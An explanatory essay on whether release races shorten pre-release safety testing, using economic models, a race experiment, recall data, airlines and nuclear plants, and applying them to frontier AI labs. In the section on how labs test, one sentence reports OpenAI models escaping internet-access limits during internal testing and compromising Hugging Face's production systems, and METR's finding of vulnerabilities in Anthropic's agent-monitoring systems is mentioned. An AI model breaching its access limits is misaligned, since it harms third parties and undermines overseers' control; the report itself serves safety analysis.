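# Whether competitive release races weaken safety testing: evidence from other industries and lessons for AI labs

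## Release races and how to measure their effect on testing

A release race is a contest in which the first to release a product or result gains more than the runner-up. This extra gain, the first-mover reward, might be a patent or customers who would find it hard to switch later. Drug companies, aircraft makers, phone makers and research scientists have all run such races, and frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now in one. The worry is that firms in a race will cut back on pre-release testing, the checks for dangerous defects that a firm makes before a product reaches its users, because testing takes time.

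Economists have modelled contests of this kind since at least 1979, starting with patent races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces this work from those early models to recent ones about AI, including a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe.

Release races should be distinguished from two similar pressures. The first is price competition. A maker of generic drugs may skimp on quality control because its margins are thin, regardless of timing. The second is deadlines that don't come from rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions the quarterly pressure on public companies to show investors progress, which a monopolist with impatient shareholders would also feel. A rough way to tell these pressures apart is to imagine that releasing second were as profitable as releasing first.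 The pressure of a release race would disappear, but the thin margins and the pressure from investors would remain. Firms often face all three pressures at once, which is one reason the evidence is hard to interpret.

### The causal chain

The argument that release races are dangerous has three steps: competition leads companies to test for less time or less thoroughly, weaker testing misses more defects, and those defects cause harm.

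*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) sets out the reasoning behind the first link. When several companies are working on a similar AI system, each gains more from speed than it would if it were working alone, so each can be expected to invest less in responsible development. If one company then cuts its safety, security and impact evaluation to move faster, its competitors can expect to place lower in the race, which gives them a reason to make the same cut. At the extreme, the companies could cut so much that even the winner barely benefits, after counting the gains in reputation, data, hardware and talent from being first.

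That is an argument about incentives, and each step could fail in practice. A firm might shorten its testing without weakening it, by hiring more testers or dropping only tests that duplicate others. A missed defect might be trivial, or the firm might fix it before anyone gets hurt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, treats competition as acting through evaluation, safety margins and the timing of deployment, and holds that researchers have to establish those effects in each setting. So a study that finds more accidents in more competitive industries, without examining testing, doesn't show whether weaker testing caused them. If a study finds only that testing got shorter, it still has to establish whether that led to more harm.

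### Three measures and how each misleads

Researchers mostly measure testing time, defect rates or recalls.

Testing time is closest to the first link. It is usually measured by the testing window, the time between testers getting a near-final product and its release. But days are a poor proxy for work, since ten testers can do in one week what two do in five weeks. It is also often unclear when the window opened. METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, dated its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. But METR had examined an early snapshot of the model, so a measure that counts only tests of the near-final version would have to leave those weeks out.

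Defect rates come closer to measuring the second link, but they depend heavily on how hard anyone looked for defects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built its main safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also warns against comparing most scores with those in earlier system cards, because the tests, graders and policies change. A lab that writes harder tests will therefore report more failures for the same model. Conversely, a clean result can make a model look more reliable than it is. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

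Recalls, in which firms withdraw or repair defective products they have already sold, are the most likely of the three measures to mislead people, because firms decide whether to issue them. They seem the most reliable because regulators publish counts of them.

*What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) draws on 510 academic and practitioner reports, ten sets of recall data and interviews with 25 practitioners. It describes recall as a strategic choice about whether and when to act. Regulators seldom force recalls. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), supervised 25,450 recalls between 1966 and late 2021 and classified 21% of them as influenced by the agency. For the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees US food, drugs and medical devices, 0.34% of recalls between 2002 and 2020 were mandated or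 influenced.

A firm can have a financial reason not to recall a defective product. Astvansh and colleagues cite a 1989 estimate by Bromiley and Marcus for 1.5 million defective economy cars, in 1981 dollars. Leaving the defect uncorrected saved the maker $16.5 million to $34.5 million, and introducing the car early gained it $12.4 million to $20.1 million. Legal liabilities were $23.6 million to $33.6 million. On those figures, the maker's net gain was about $5 million to $21 million. The estimate is old and concerns one product, but it gives a reason to doubt that firms recall everything they should.

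How managers think also affects recall decisions. George Ball, a former manufacturing manager who now studies recalls, described in The Conversation a study of managers at medical device firms. They were less likely to recall a device if they expected physicians to spot the defect before using it. Managers who scored as reflective on a short test recalled devices much less often than intuitive ones, perhaps because they kept waiting for more data. Inspections also vary in how well they detect problems. In another of Ball's studies, the FDA's ratings of a factory predicted later recalls only when the inspector had never visited the factory before.

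What counts as a recall also differs by industry. Volkswagen recalled 2017 Jettas because the identification number on the body did not match the plate by the windshield, which endangered nobody. Regulators do not use the term for aircraft, because companies rather than consumers buy them. After the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, Boeing issued a "service bulletin" and the aviation regulator a "directive". A ranking of industries by recall counts would therefore show no recalls for commercial aviation. The term also fits AI models badly, since a lab can alter a model on its own servers without customers returning anything.

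A rise in recalls is therefore ambiguous, as the US car market in 2014 shows. Carmakers recalled almost 64 million vehicles that year, more than double the previous record of 30.8 million, set in 2004. The Associated Press' *US safety agency says automakers recalled nearly 64M vehicles last year* attributes part of General Motors' total of nearly 27 million to a companywide safety review, which followed the firm's recall of a deadly ignition switch. The scandal may have made other carmakers more vigilant, according to Bangor Daily News (2015), and several investigations concluded that General Motors should have recalled the cars years earlier. The 2014 peak thus reflects when firms started looking for defects, and is weak evidence of how well they had tested the cars before sale. The reported figures also changed within a year. Fortune (2016) gave the 2014 recall total as 50.99 million, and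 the number of deaths linked to the switch had grown from at least 52 to 124.

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, by Wowak, Ball and colleagues, provides more systematic evidence that vigilance raises recall counts. It covers 4,271 medical recalls by 92 publicly traded firms between 2002 and 2013. European Pharmaceutical Review reported that firms with women on their boards announced 120% more of the minor recalls that a company could have kept from regulators, and announced severe recalls 28 days sooner. A raw count therefore makes the more conscientious firms' products look worse. Severe recalls are probably the better measure, since managers have less room to avoid them. The delay between finding a defect and acting on it is also informative.

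### Disasters, comparisons and a few terms

Much of the writing on rushed products consists of case histories chosen because something went wrong. Such cases cannot show on their own whether races make failures more likely. Suppose that 200 firms each launch a product, 100 in release races and 100 not, and that five launches in each group end in disaster. A historian who studies only the ten disasters will find that five involved a race, very likely with memos about the schedule and engineers who wanted another month. The historian will not learn that the other 95 races ended without a disaster, or that the disaster rate was 5% with or without a race. Case histories can still show which test a firm skipped, who decided to skip it and whether that test would have caught the defect.

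To learn how often races cause safety failures, a researcher needs a control group of similar firms or products that did not face the same pressure. Such a group is hard to find because firms do not enter races at random. A company that enters one may be bolder, poorer or better at engineering than one that stays out, and any of these differences could affect its safety record.

A natural experiment avoids some of these problems. It is a change that affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. If a government cuts the tariff on imported toasters but not on kettles, and neither group's testing habits influenced that decision, toaster makers face new rivals while kettle makers do not. A researcher can then compare how testing changed in the two groups. The comparison works only if testing would otherwise have changed similarly in both. A tariff cut also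 mainly increases price competition, so even a clean result would bear on release races only indirectly.

Studies often express their results in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average. If five products got 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 days of testing, the average is 30 days and the standard deviation is about seven. If a rival's arrival cut testing by seven days, that would be a cut of about one standard deviation, which is large for that group. If testing times had ranged from 5 to 300 days, the same cut would be small. When numbers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average.

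### How AI labs test a model before release

AI labs do most of their own testing. During training, a lab saves snapshots of the model and tests several of them. These often include a version without safeguards, to show what the model could do if the safeguards failed. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists automated tests, attempts by outside experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, assessments by third parties, and "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Specialists write up the findings and collect comments from colleagues. A named officer then has the final say on how the model changes the company's assessment of risk.

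A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which test results require safeguards, delay or a halt. A system card reports the tests the lab ran on a particular model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from cyberattack skills to honesty and other aspects of alignment. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

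A lab may still release a model that crosses a line in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company's framework labels "Critical". OpenAI released it with stronger protections. A lab can also restrict a release voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners and noted that its framework had not required this.

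Outside testers usually get less access than staff do. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, using the model's API and some information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for letting evaluators work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. METR first worked this way in March 2026, when it examined the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

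That kind of access matters because AI models can do damage before release. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Labs also use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review. A testing window that ends on the day of public release leaves out this period.

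### Three views

There are roughly three views of release races. Some people think races shorten testing and so make products more dangerous. Others think competition keeps firms careful, because a firm that sells something unsafe loses customers and pays damages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for this, listing liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome of a race. A third group accepts that speed carries some risk but thinks it can be worth it, because delays also hurt people the product would have helped. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) contains a little of this reasoning. The company wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", so it set the safeguards to err on the side of blocking harmless requests, and it pointed to the good such models were already doing in cyber defence and drug research.

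Much of the disagreement is factual. People dispute whether rivalry itself reduces testing, or whether firms that cut corners would have done so anyway because of thin margins, impatient investors or bad management. They also dispute whether less testing time leads to more harm, which depends on what testers would have found in the lost weeks. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview offers a small piece of evidence on the second question. Late in its evaluations, the company discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities, and it might have missed them on a shorter schedule.

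The remaining dispute is whether buyers can tell when a firm has skipped safety tests. If they can, a firm can win sales by testing carefully, and competition may replace some regulation. Otherwise, a firm that skips a test saves time without losing customers. Buyers of AI models can consult system cards, but the labs write those themselves.

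## The argument that races shorten testing

The case that races shorten testing is strongest in theoretical models. A modeler can change only the race and keep the firm, its product and its engineers the same, which nobody can do with a real company. The models also help to identify which features of a race shorten testing, and the number of competitors is only one of them.

### A worked example

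Suppose a firm has finished building a product and has to decide how many months, m, to test it. Testing catches a share 1 − e^(−km) of the dangerous defects, where k measures how fast testers find them. Each extra month catches fewer defects than the one before. If k = 0.5, one month catches 39% of the defects, two months 63% and six months 95%.

Meanwhile, a rival might release first. Suppose this happens at a rate of λ per month, so the chance that the firm is still ahead after m months is e^(−λm). At λ = 0.05, the rival has roughly a 5% chance of releasing first in any given month. Suppose also that the winner's payoff is proportional to the share of defects it caught and the loser gets nothing.

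The firm's expected payoff is then e^(−λm) × (1 − e^(−km)). More testing lowers the first factor and raises the second. The firm should stop when another month of testing would improve the product by no larger a percentage than it would reduce the chance of winning. This happens at m = ln(1 + k/λ)/k, and the share of defects the firm misses is λ/(k + λ).

With one slow rival (λ = 0.05), the firm tests for 4.8 months and misses 9% of the defects. With four such rivals, or a single rival four times as fast, λ rises to 0.2, and the firm tests for 2.5 months and misses 29%. The firm tests less because of the added competition, not because it has become careless. If it had still tested for 4.8 months, its chance of releasing first would have been 38% instead of 61%, and its expected payoff about a fifth lower.

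Now suppose the losers get something too.

| Rate of rival release (λ) | Share of the prize a loser keeps | Months of testing | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 4.5 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 7.9 | 2% |

If losers keep half the prize, the firm tests for nearly as long against four rivals as it does against one when the winner takes everything. If losers keep 80%, it tests for longer. The size of the first-mover reward therefore matters as much as the number of rivals. Two firms competing for a single patent may well test less than ten firms whose customers are willing to wait.

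The example assumes part of its conclusion. In it, testing takes time, and the firm can't speed it up by hiring more testers. The firm also has no reason to hurry except its rivals, so without them it would test forever.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, give a more general version that fixes the last problem. They built it for scientists racing to publish and also tested it on data from real races. A scientist in their model discounts the future, so she values a reward less the later it comes. Without a rival, she stops work when the rate at which her project's quality is improving falls to her discount rate. The risk that a rival will publish first acts like a higher discount rate, so she stops sooner.

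The increase is larger when the scientist is likely to have a rival, when the two probably started at about the same time, and when the winner gets much more of the credit. It disappears if first and second place share the credit equally. In Hill and Stein's model, society would want the scientist to work as long as she would have without a rival, because it doesn't care who finishes first. The time saved by racing therefore doesn't make up for the lost quality in this model.

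In their model, projects with more potential attract more investment from would-be competitors, which makes a race more likely, so scientists finish the most promising projects fastest and do them worst. If AI release races work the same way, the products with the largest potential rewards would get the least testing relative to what they need.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) applies similar reasoning to AI. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

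A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore represents the first-mover reward. Skill mostly decides the race when the other important parameter, μ, is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is small.

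Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. Its own AI also becomes more dangerous by ε, but this only matters if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain equals the expected loss when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

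With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. Enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear only as a product, so halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount. Four teams with e = 0.5 face the same 50% risk as two teams with e = 1.

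Surprisingly, giving teams more information can increase the risk. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. If neither knows any team's capability, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%. If both know everything, it is 42%. In that last case, a leader that is far ahead can take full precautions, but one with a close rival has to drop most of them to stay in front. Teams that don't know any capabilities can't tell when a race is close, so they can't react to it.

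These results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer if skill matters enough. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one. Full information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67% if each team knows both teams' capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows any capability, including its own.

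Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams may need to agree on limits, so their paper is not a straightforward case for secrecy. They recommend reducing enmity through steps such as sharing discoveries or merging projects.

Another assumption of the model is that safety work slows a team down. This seems right for a long series of tests before release, but less clearly right for safety work that also makes a system more useful. Someone who thinks such work is common can accept the algebra and still expect labs to be careful.

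In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms means that a larger share goes to speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. They also find that above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they would expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

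*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the size of the effect. It models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power each puts into research would extend it to 69 months. The labs hurry because each wants to win and bears only part of the catastrophic risk that its speed creates.

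Removing the contest from the model shows how much the desire to win adds to the risk of catastrophe. If a race at full speed carries a 75% risk, removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the race carries a 25% risk, it closes 69%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the model first makes each lab bear the full risk it creates, because that change closes part of the gap itself. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk case.

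These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of what real labs would do. The strength of the contest was chosen so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, so the model assumes the speed of the race and is used to explore what could explain it.

In the same model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab published its findings immediately. This is compatible with what Armstrong and colleagues found about openness, though the two results can seem opposed. Labs that share all their discoveries can't get ahead of each other, so they don't have the reason to hurry that a lab has when it learns only that a rival is close behind.

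### Launching now or testing first

Unlike these models, *I Don’t “Recall”* (Kim, Koenigsberg and Ofek, 2022) includes the choice between launching now and waiting for tests. Two or more firms have an innovation to launch, and each decides whether to test it first. Testing takes time but guarantees a product without defects or safety problems. A firm that launches without testing may have to recall the product, which costs money and damages its reputation when it tries to sell the product again.

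A hypothetical example shows how competition can shorten testing. Suppose two firms share a market worth 100. If they launch at the same time, each earns 50. If one launches immediately while the other tests, the early firm earns 80 and the late one 20. Launching without testing also brings an expected recall cost of 15.

If both firms test, each makes 50. If only one tests, it makes 20 and its rival makes 65. If both skip testing, each makes 35. Each firm therefore earns more by skipping, whatever the other does, but when both skip, each makes 15 less than if both had tested. Kim and colleagues find that competition can lead firms to skip testing in this way, even though both would earn more if they committed to it.

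With these numbers, a firm would delay once the expected cost of a recall exceeded 30, the amount it gains by launching early. It would therefore have more reason to test if a recall were more likely or more expensive, or if customers were willing to wait for the later product.

In the full game, firms are most inclined to test when consumers are either very alike or very different from one another. Heavier consequences from a recall can make a firm more inclined to rush if a rival might go bankrupt, presumably because a failed launch could remove the rival and leave the survivor with the whole market. This complicates the usual hope that legal liability will discourage racing.

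Firms caught in this trap would be better off under a rule that made all of them test, so they may have a selfish reason to support one. If only one firm promises to test, it doesn't get this benefit, because its rivals can still launch first.

### An experiment with a paid race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave like this when real money is at stake. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they recruited participants online and paired them as companies in a technology race. Their main regressions cover 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

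In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

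Even in the 90% version, players have a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If a game lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 points each. A player who switches to Unsafe just once takes a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an expected 99 points. Because a tiny lead is worth so much, the game is a fairly pure example of a large first-mover reward.

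Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

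The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison but disappears in regressions that control for other factors. The groups also played at different times and had different compositions, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. It is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the risk level.

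The more interesting findings come from exploratory comparisons, which the researchers chose after seeing that their hypotheses had failed. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the most detailed regression, this multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 for a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position in the race. Players who were behind also seemed to choose Unsafe more often.

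The evidence for the link with the rival's last move is much stronger than the evidence for the effect of being behind. The link appears in all the main regressions that include it, although it is weaker and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance. The effect of being behind is significant in one detailed regression (p = 0.048) but not in another that leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The paper's title attributes unsafe development to falling behind, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

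The rules of the game may also explain part of the effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had no setback to fear from choosing Unsafe. A real company that trails its rivals can still hurt people by releasing a dangerous product, and face consequences for it.

Exploratory results are useful for deciding what to test next, but they are poor evidence that an effect is real, because a researcher who makes enough comparisons will find some that pass by chance. With 20 independent comparisons of pure noise, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test. A new experiment with a preregistered test of the effect of a rival's last move would be far more convincing.

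*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with AI language models as the players and extended it to more than two companies. The models followed extreme policies and humans varied more, so AI players are probably not a good substitute for people in such a replication.

The results also don't show that one player's unsafe choice caused the other's. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against a causal reading because the players had been reacting to each other since the first round.

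The experiment also has a more basic problem. It can't show that racing made people less safe, because it had no control group in which people played alone or the runner-up kept most of the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, and that may be right, but they didn't vary that pressure in the experiment.

The game also leaves out most of what might restrain a real company. It had no customers who could refuse to buy an unsafe product, no injured people who could sue and no regulator who could block a release. All the risk fell on the player who took it, whereas an unsafe product can harm people who had no say. Players could see their exact risk on the screen, while a company that skips a test often doesn't know what the test would have shown. Players also had no way to be both fast and safe.

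## The argument that competition keeps firms careful

Supporters of the opposing view mainly point to customers who can leave and injured people who can sue, two restraints that the experiment left out. They argue that a firm with rivals has more to lose from a dangerous defect than a monopolist does. If one of five airlines on a route has a fatal crash, passengers can book with the other four. If the route has only one airline, most passengers will probably keep flying with it, because the alternative may be a day's drive.

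Some broad evidence supports this view. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, found that firms under greater competitive threat committed fewer violations and paid lower penalties. These firms also had better worker safety practices and were more likely to use credible auditors. Customers and other stakeholders reacted badly to violations, and more strongly where competition was fiercer. But these results cover misconduct in general and don't show how long firms tested new products. The violation data also include only violations that somebody caught.

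### Reputation and liability

If buyers knew exactly how safe every product was, the number of rivals might not affect safety. Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, discuss a traditional model with this result. Suppose each drill causes an average of $5 worth of injuries. Informed buyers will pay $5 less for it than for a perfectly safe drill, so the manufacturer gains by spending up to $5 per drill to remove the danger. A monopolist has the same incentive as one of twenty manufacturers. The incentive is also the same if courts make the manufacturer pay for injuries, because it then loses the $5 in damages instead of through a lower price.

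This result assumes that firms pay for safety on each unit, but a firm pays for pre-release testing once, however many units it sells. Suppose a test costs $1 million and prevents $2 of expected harm per unit. A firm that sells 800,000 units should run it, but if two firms sell 400,000 each, neither should. Competition could therefore reduce testing even with perfectly informed buyers and no race, unless lower prices increased total sales enough to justify testing by each firm.

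Buyers usually know much less than this. The prospect of losing future sales may still stop a firm from skipping tests. In models of reputation such as Klein and Leffler's from 1981, a firm earns a profit each year as long as customers trust it, and forfeits that profit if they catch it cheating.

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year if it tests carefully. At a 10% annual discount rate, the business is worth $100 million. Skipping tests would save $4 million a year, but customers would discover this at a rate of 10% a year and leave for good. The business would then be worth $14 million ÷ (0.10 + 0.10), or $70 million, so the firm keeps testing. The table compares this firm with a monopolist that would keep 90% of its profit after customers found out, and with a firm whose many rivals have forced its prices down.

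| Market | Yearly profit with testing | Value of business with testing | Value without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | $20 million | $200 million | $210 million |
| A few rivals | $10 million | $100 million | $70 million |
| Many rivals | $2 million | $20 million | $30 million |

Only the firm with a few rivals tests its product. The monopolist has a valuable business, but it would keep most of it after a safety failure, so it has little reason to test. The firm with many rivals would lose its whole business, but that business is worth too little to justify testing. Competition therefore encourages testing when it lets customers switch to a rival, and discourages it when it removes the profit that makes a reputation worth protecting.

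A release race can undo the benefit. If skipping tests also let the firm with a few rivals release first and earn an extra $40 million, skipping them would be worth $110 million in total, and the firm would stop testing. With these numbers, reputation keeps the firm careful only if the first-mover reward is below $30 million.

Liability can make a firm test when concern for its reputation is not enough. Suppose skipping the tests would cause $5 million of harm a year. The firm with many rivals would resume testing if courts made it pay for more than $2 million of that harm, while the firm with a few rivals would test even without the threat of a lawsuit.

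When firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, customers who expect full compensation have less reason to use those products carefully. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, include this problem in a model of several firms selling somewhat different products. They find that partial liability, combined with concern for reputation, can motivate firms to invest in safety.

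The effect of competition in the model depends on its source. If products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation earns less. This weakens the incentive to be safe, so society needs more liability to compensate. Adding firms also makes a reputation less valuable, but it changes the gain from cutting safety as well. For example, a firm with a smaller market share may save money on fewer units. Extra rivals make firms more careful if the gain from cutting safety falls by more than the value of a reputation, and less careful otherwise.

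In a 2015 draft of Chen and Hua's model, the gain from cutting safety fell as the number of firms rose, but in the published version it can rise or fall. As more firms enter, the best level of liability can therefore increase over one range of firm numbers and decrease over another. The model covers firms that already share a market, so it is more relevant to price competition than to release races.

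### Airlines after 1978

The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, which let them compete on fares and made it easier for new ones to enter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, defended deregulation in an article by pointing out that fatal accidents had fallen from an average of 6.3 a year to 3.8. But flying had been getting safer for decades. In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) projected the 1955–1977 trend forward and found that later accident rates stayed close to it, apart from a slight rise above it in 1987–1990. Deregulation therefore seems to have made little difference to safety.

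The evidence on maintenance is more specific. Rose reports Oster and Zorn's finding that accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71% per flight between 1970–78 and 1979–85, compared with 54% for all accidents. Kennet studied 42 jet engines at seven airlines and found that after deregulation they went longer between maintenance shop visits but were no more likely to shut down. The sample is small, but it suggests that the airlines could drop some maintenance without making their engines less reliable.

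New airlines had a worse record on deaths. Barnett and Higgins estimated that between 1979 and 1986 a passenger's risk of dying was 1 in 11.8 million per flight on an established airline and 1 in 870,000 on a new one. But the figure for new airlines is based on only three crashes, and most studies that also count non-fatal accidents found new airlines no worse than established ones.

Other studies looked at whether passengers avoid an airline after it has a crash. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no loss of demand after crashes between 1960 and 1977, when the government still regulated fares. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the airlines involved lost an average of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. Supporters of competition would predict such a loss, but the estimate is imprecise and at best marginally significant.

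Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites a larger loss in Taiwan, about 22% a month for two and a half months. Demand for other airlines there also fell by 5%, so competitors bore part of the cost of one airline's crash. Savage argues that passengers can recognise a notoriously bad airline but can't rank the rest, since crashes are rare and often have odd causes. An airline that became safer than its rivals would struggle to charge more for it, and one that became careless might not have visibly more crashes for several years.

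Aircraft makers are more relevant to release races, because they could have found a design flaw before sale. When a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its stock market value in four days. It lost another 10% when the FAA grounded the fleet. Investors barely reacted to a second DC-10 crash in 1989, even though early reports blamed the design of the hydraulic system. About a third of passengers who booked in the next two weeks avoided the plane, but its share of bookings was almost back to normal within eight weeks. Rose concludes that the evidence doesn't show whether reputation or FAA intervention gives manufacturers more reason to be careful.

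Profit matters to safety too. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profit margin, so that the cost of a crash couldn't distort the comparison. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

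This estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the link is larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compares each airline with itself over time. Good management, which could make an airline both safe and profitable, therefore probably doesn't fully explain the link. The link seems strongest among smaller airlines, and there is no clear link among the largest.

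Rose's finding fits the idea that firms with more to lose are more careful, though it would also appear if airlines short of cash put off repairs. Under either explanation, it weakens the case that competition improves safety, because competition tends to reduce profits. However, Rose measured profitability, not the number of rivals, and didn't treat the result as a case for or against deregulation. The airlines were also running existing services under federal safety rules throughout, not racing to release a new product.

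### Nuclear plants after electricity deregulation

US nuclear plants allow a better comparison, because only about half of them moved into competitive markets. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many utilities with regulated prices transferred their reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that stayed regulated. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, because state electricity laws largely determined which reactors changed hands and the two groups had similar safety records beforehand.

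In a 2013 version of the study covering 103 reactors, Hausman estimated that the transfers reduced unplanned shutdowns and power changes by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. None of these reductions is statistically significant at the 5% level, partly because such events are rare. The average reactor had less than one unplanned shutdown or power change a year and one fire every 14 years. The estimates are better evidence that the transfers did no harm than that they improved safety, since a rise of more than about 6% in unplanned shutdowns and power changes, or in enforcement actions, is unlikely.

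The reactors also ran for more of the year after the transfers, which gave more time for something to go wrong. After adjusting for this, Hausman found falls of 28%, 54% and 42%, all significant at the 5% level except the fall in fires. The adjusted figures are a better measure of how carefully the companies ran their reactors, though people living nearby have more reason to care about the unadjusted ones.

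Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect on unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a short reply. The evidence gives good reason to think that competition did not make the plants noticeably less safe by these measures, and weaker reason to think that it made them safer.

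Hausman thinks any improvement came from the cost of outages. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of profit whenever it stops. Regulated utilities could pass more of that loss on to their customers. One company that had bought several reactors flew a specialist and his equipment between them on the company jet to fix a generator. Households can't tell which plant produced their electricity, so any improvement did not come from customers switching after an accident.

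This incentive protects the public only if an unsafe plant has to stop operating. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down plants it considers unsafe, and Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation. The industry also had its own system of peer inspection. The study could not measure the risk of a catastrophic accident, for which the law limits the owners' liability.

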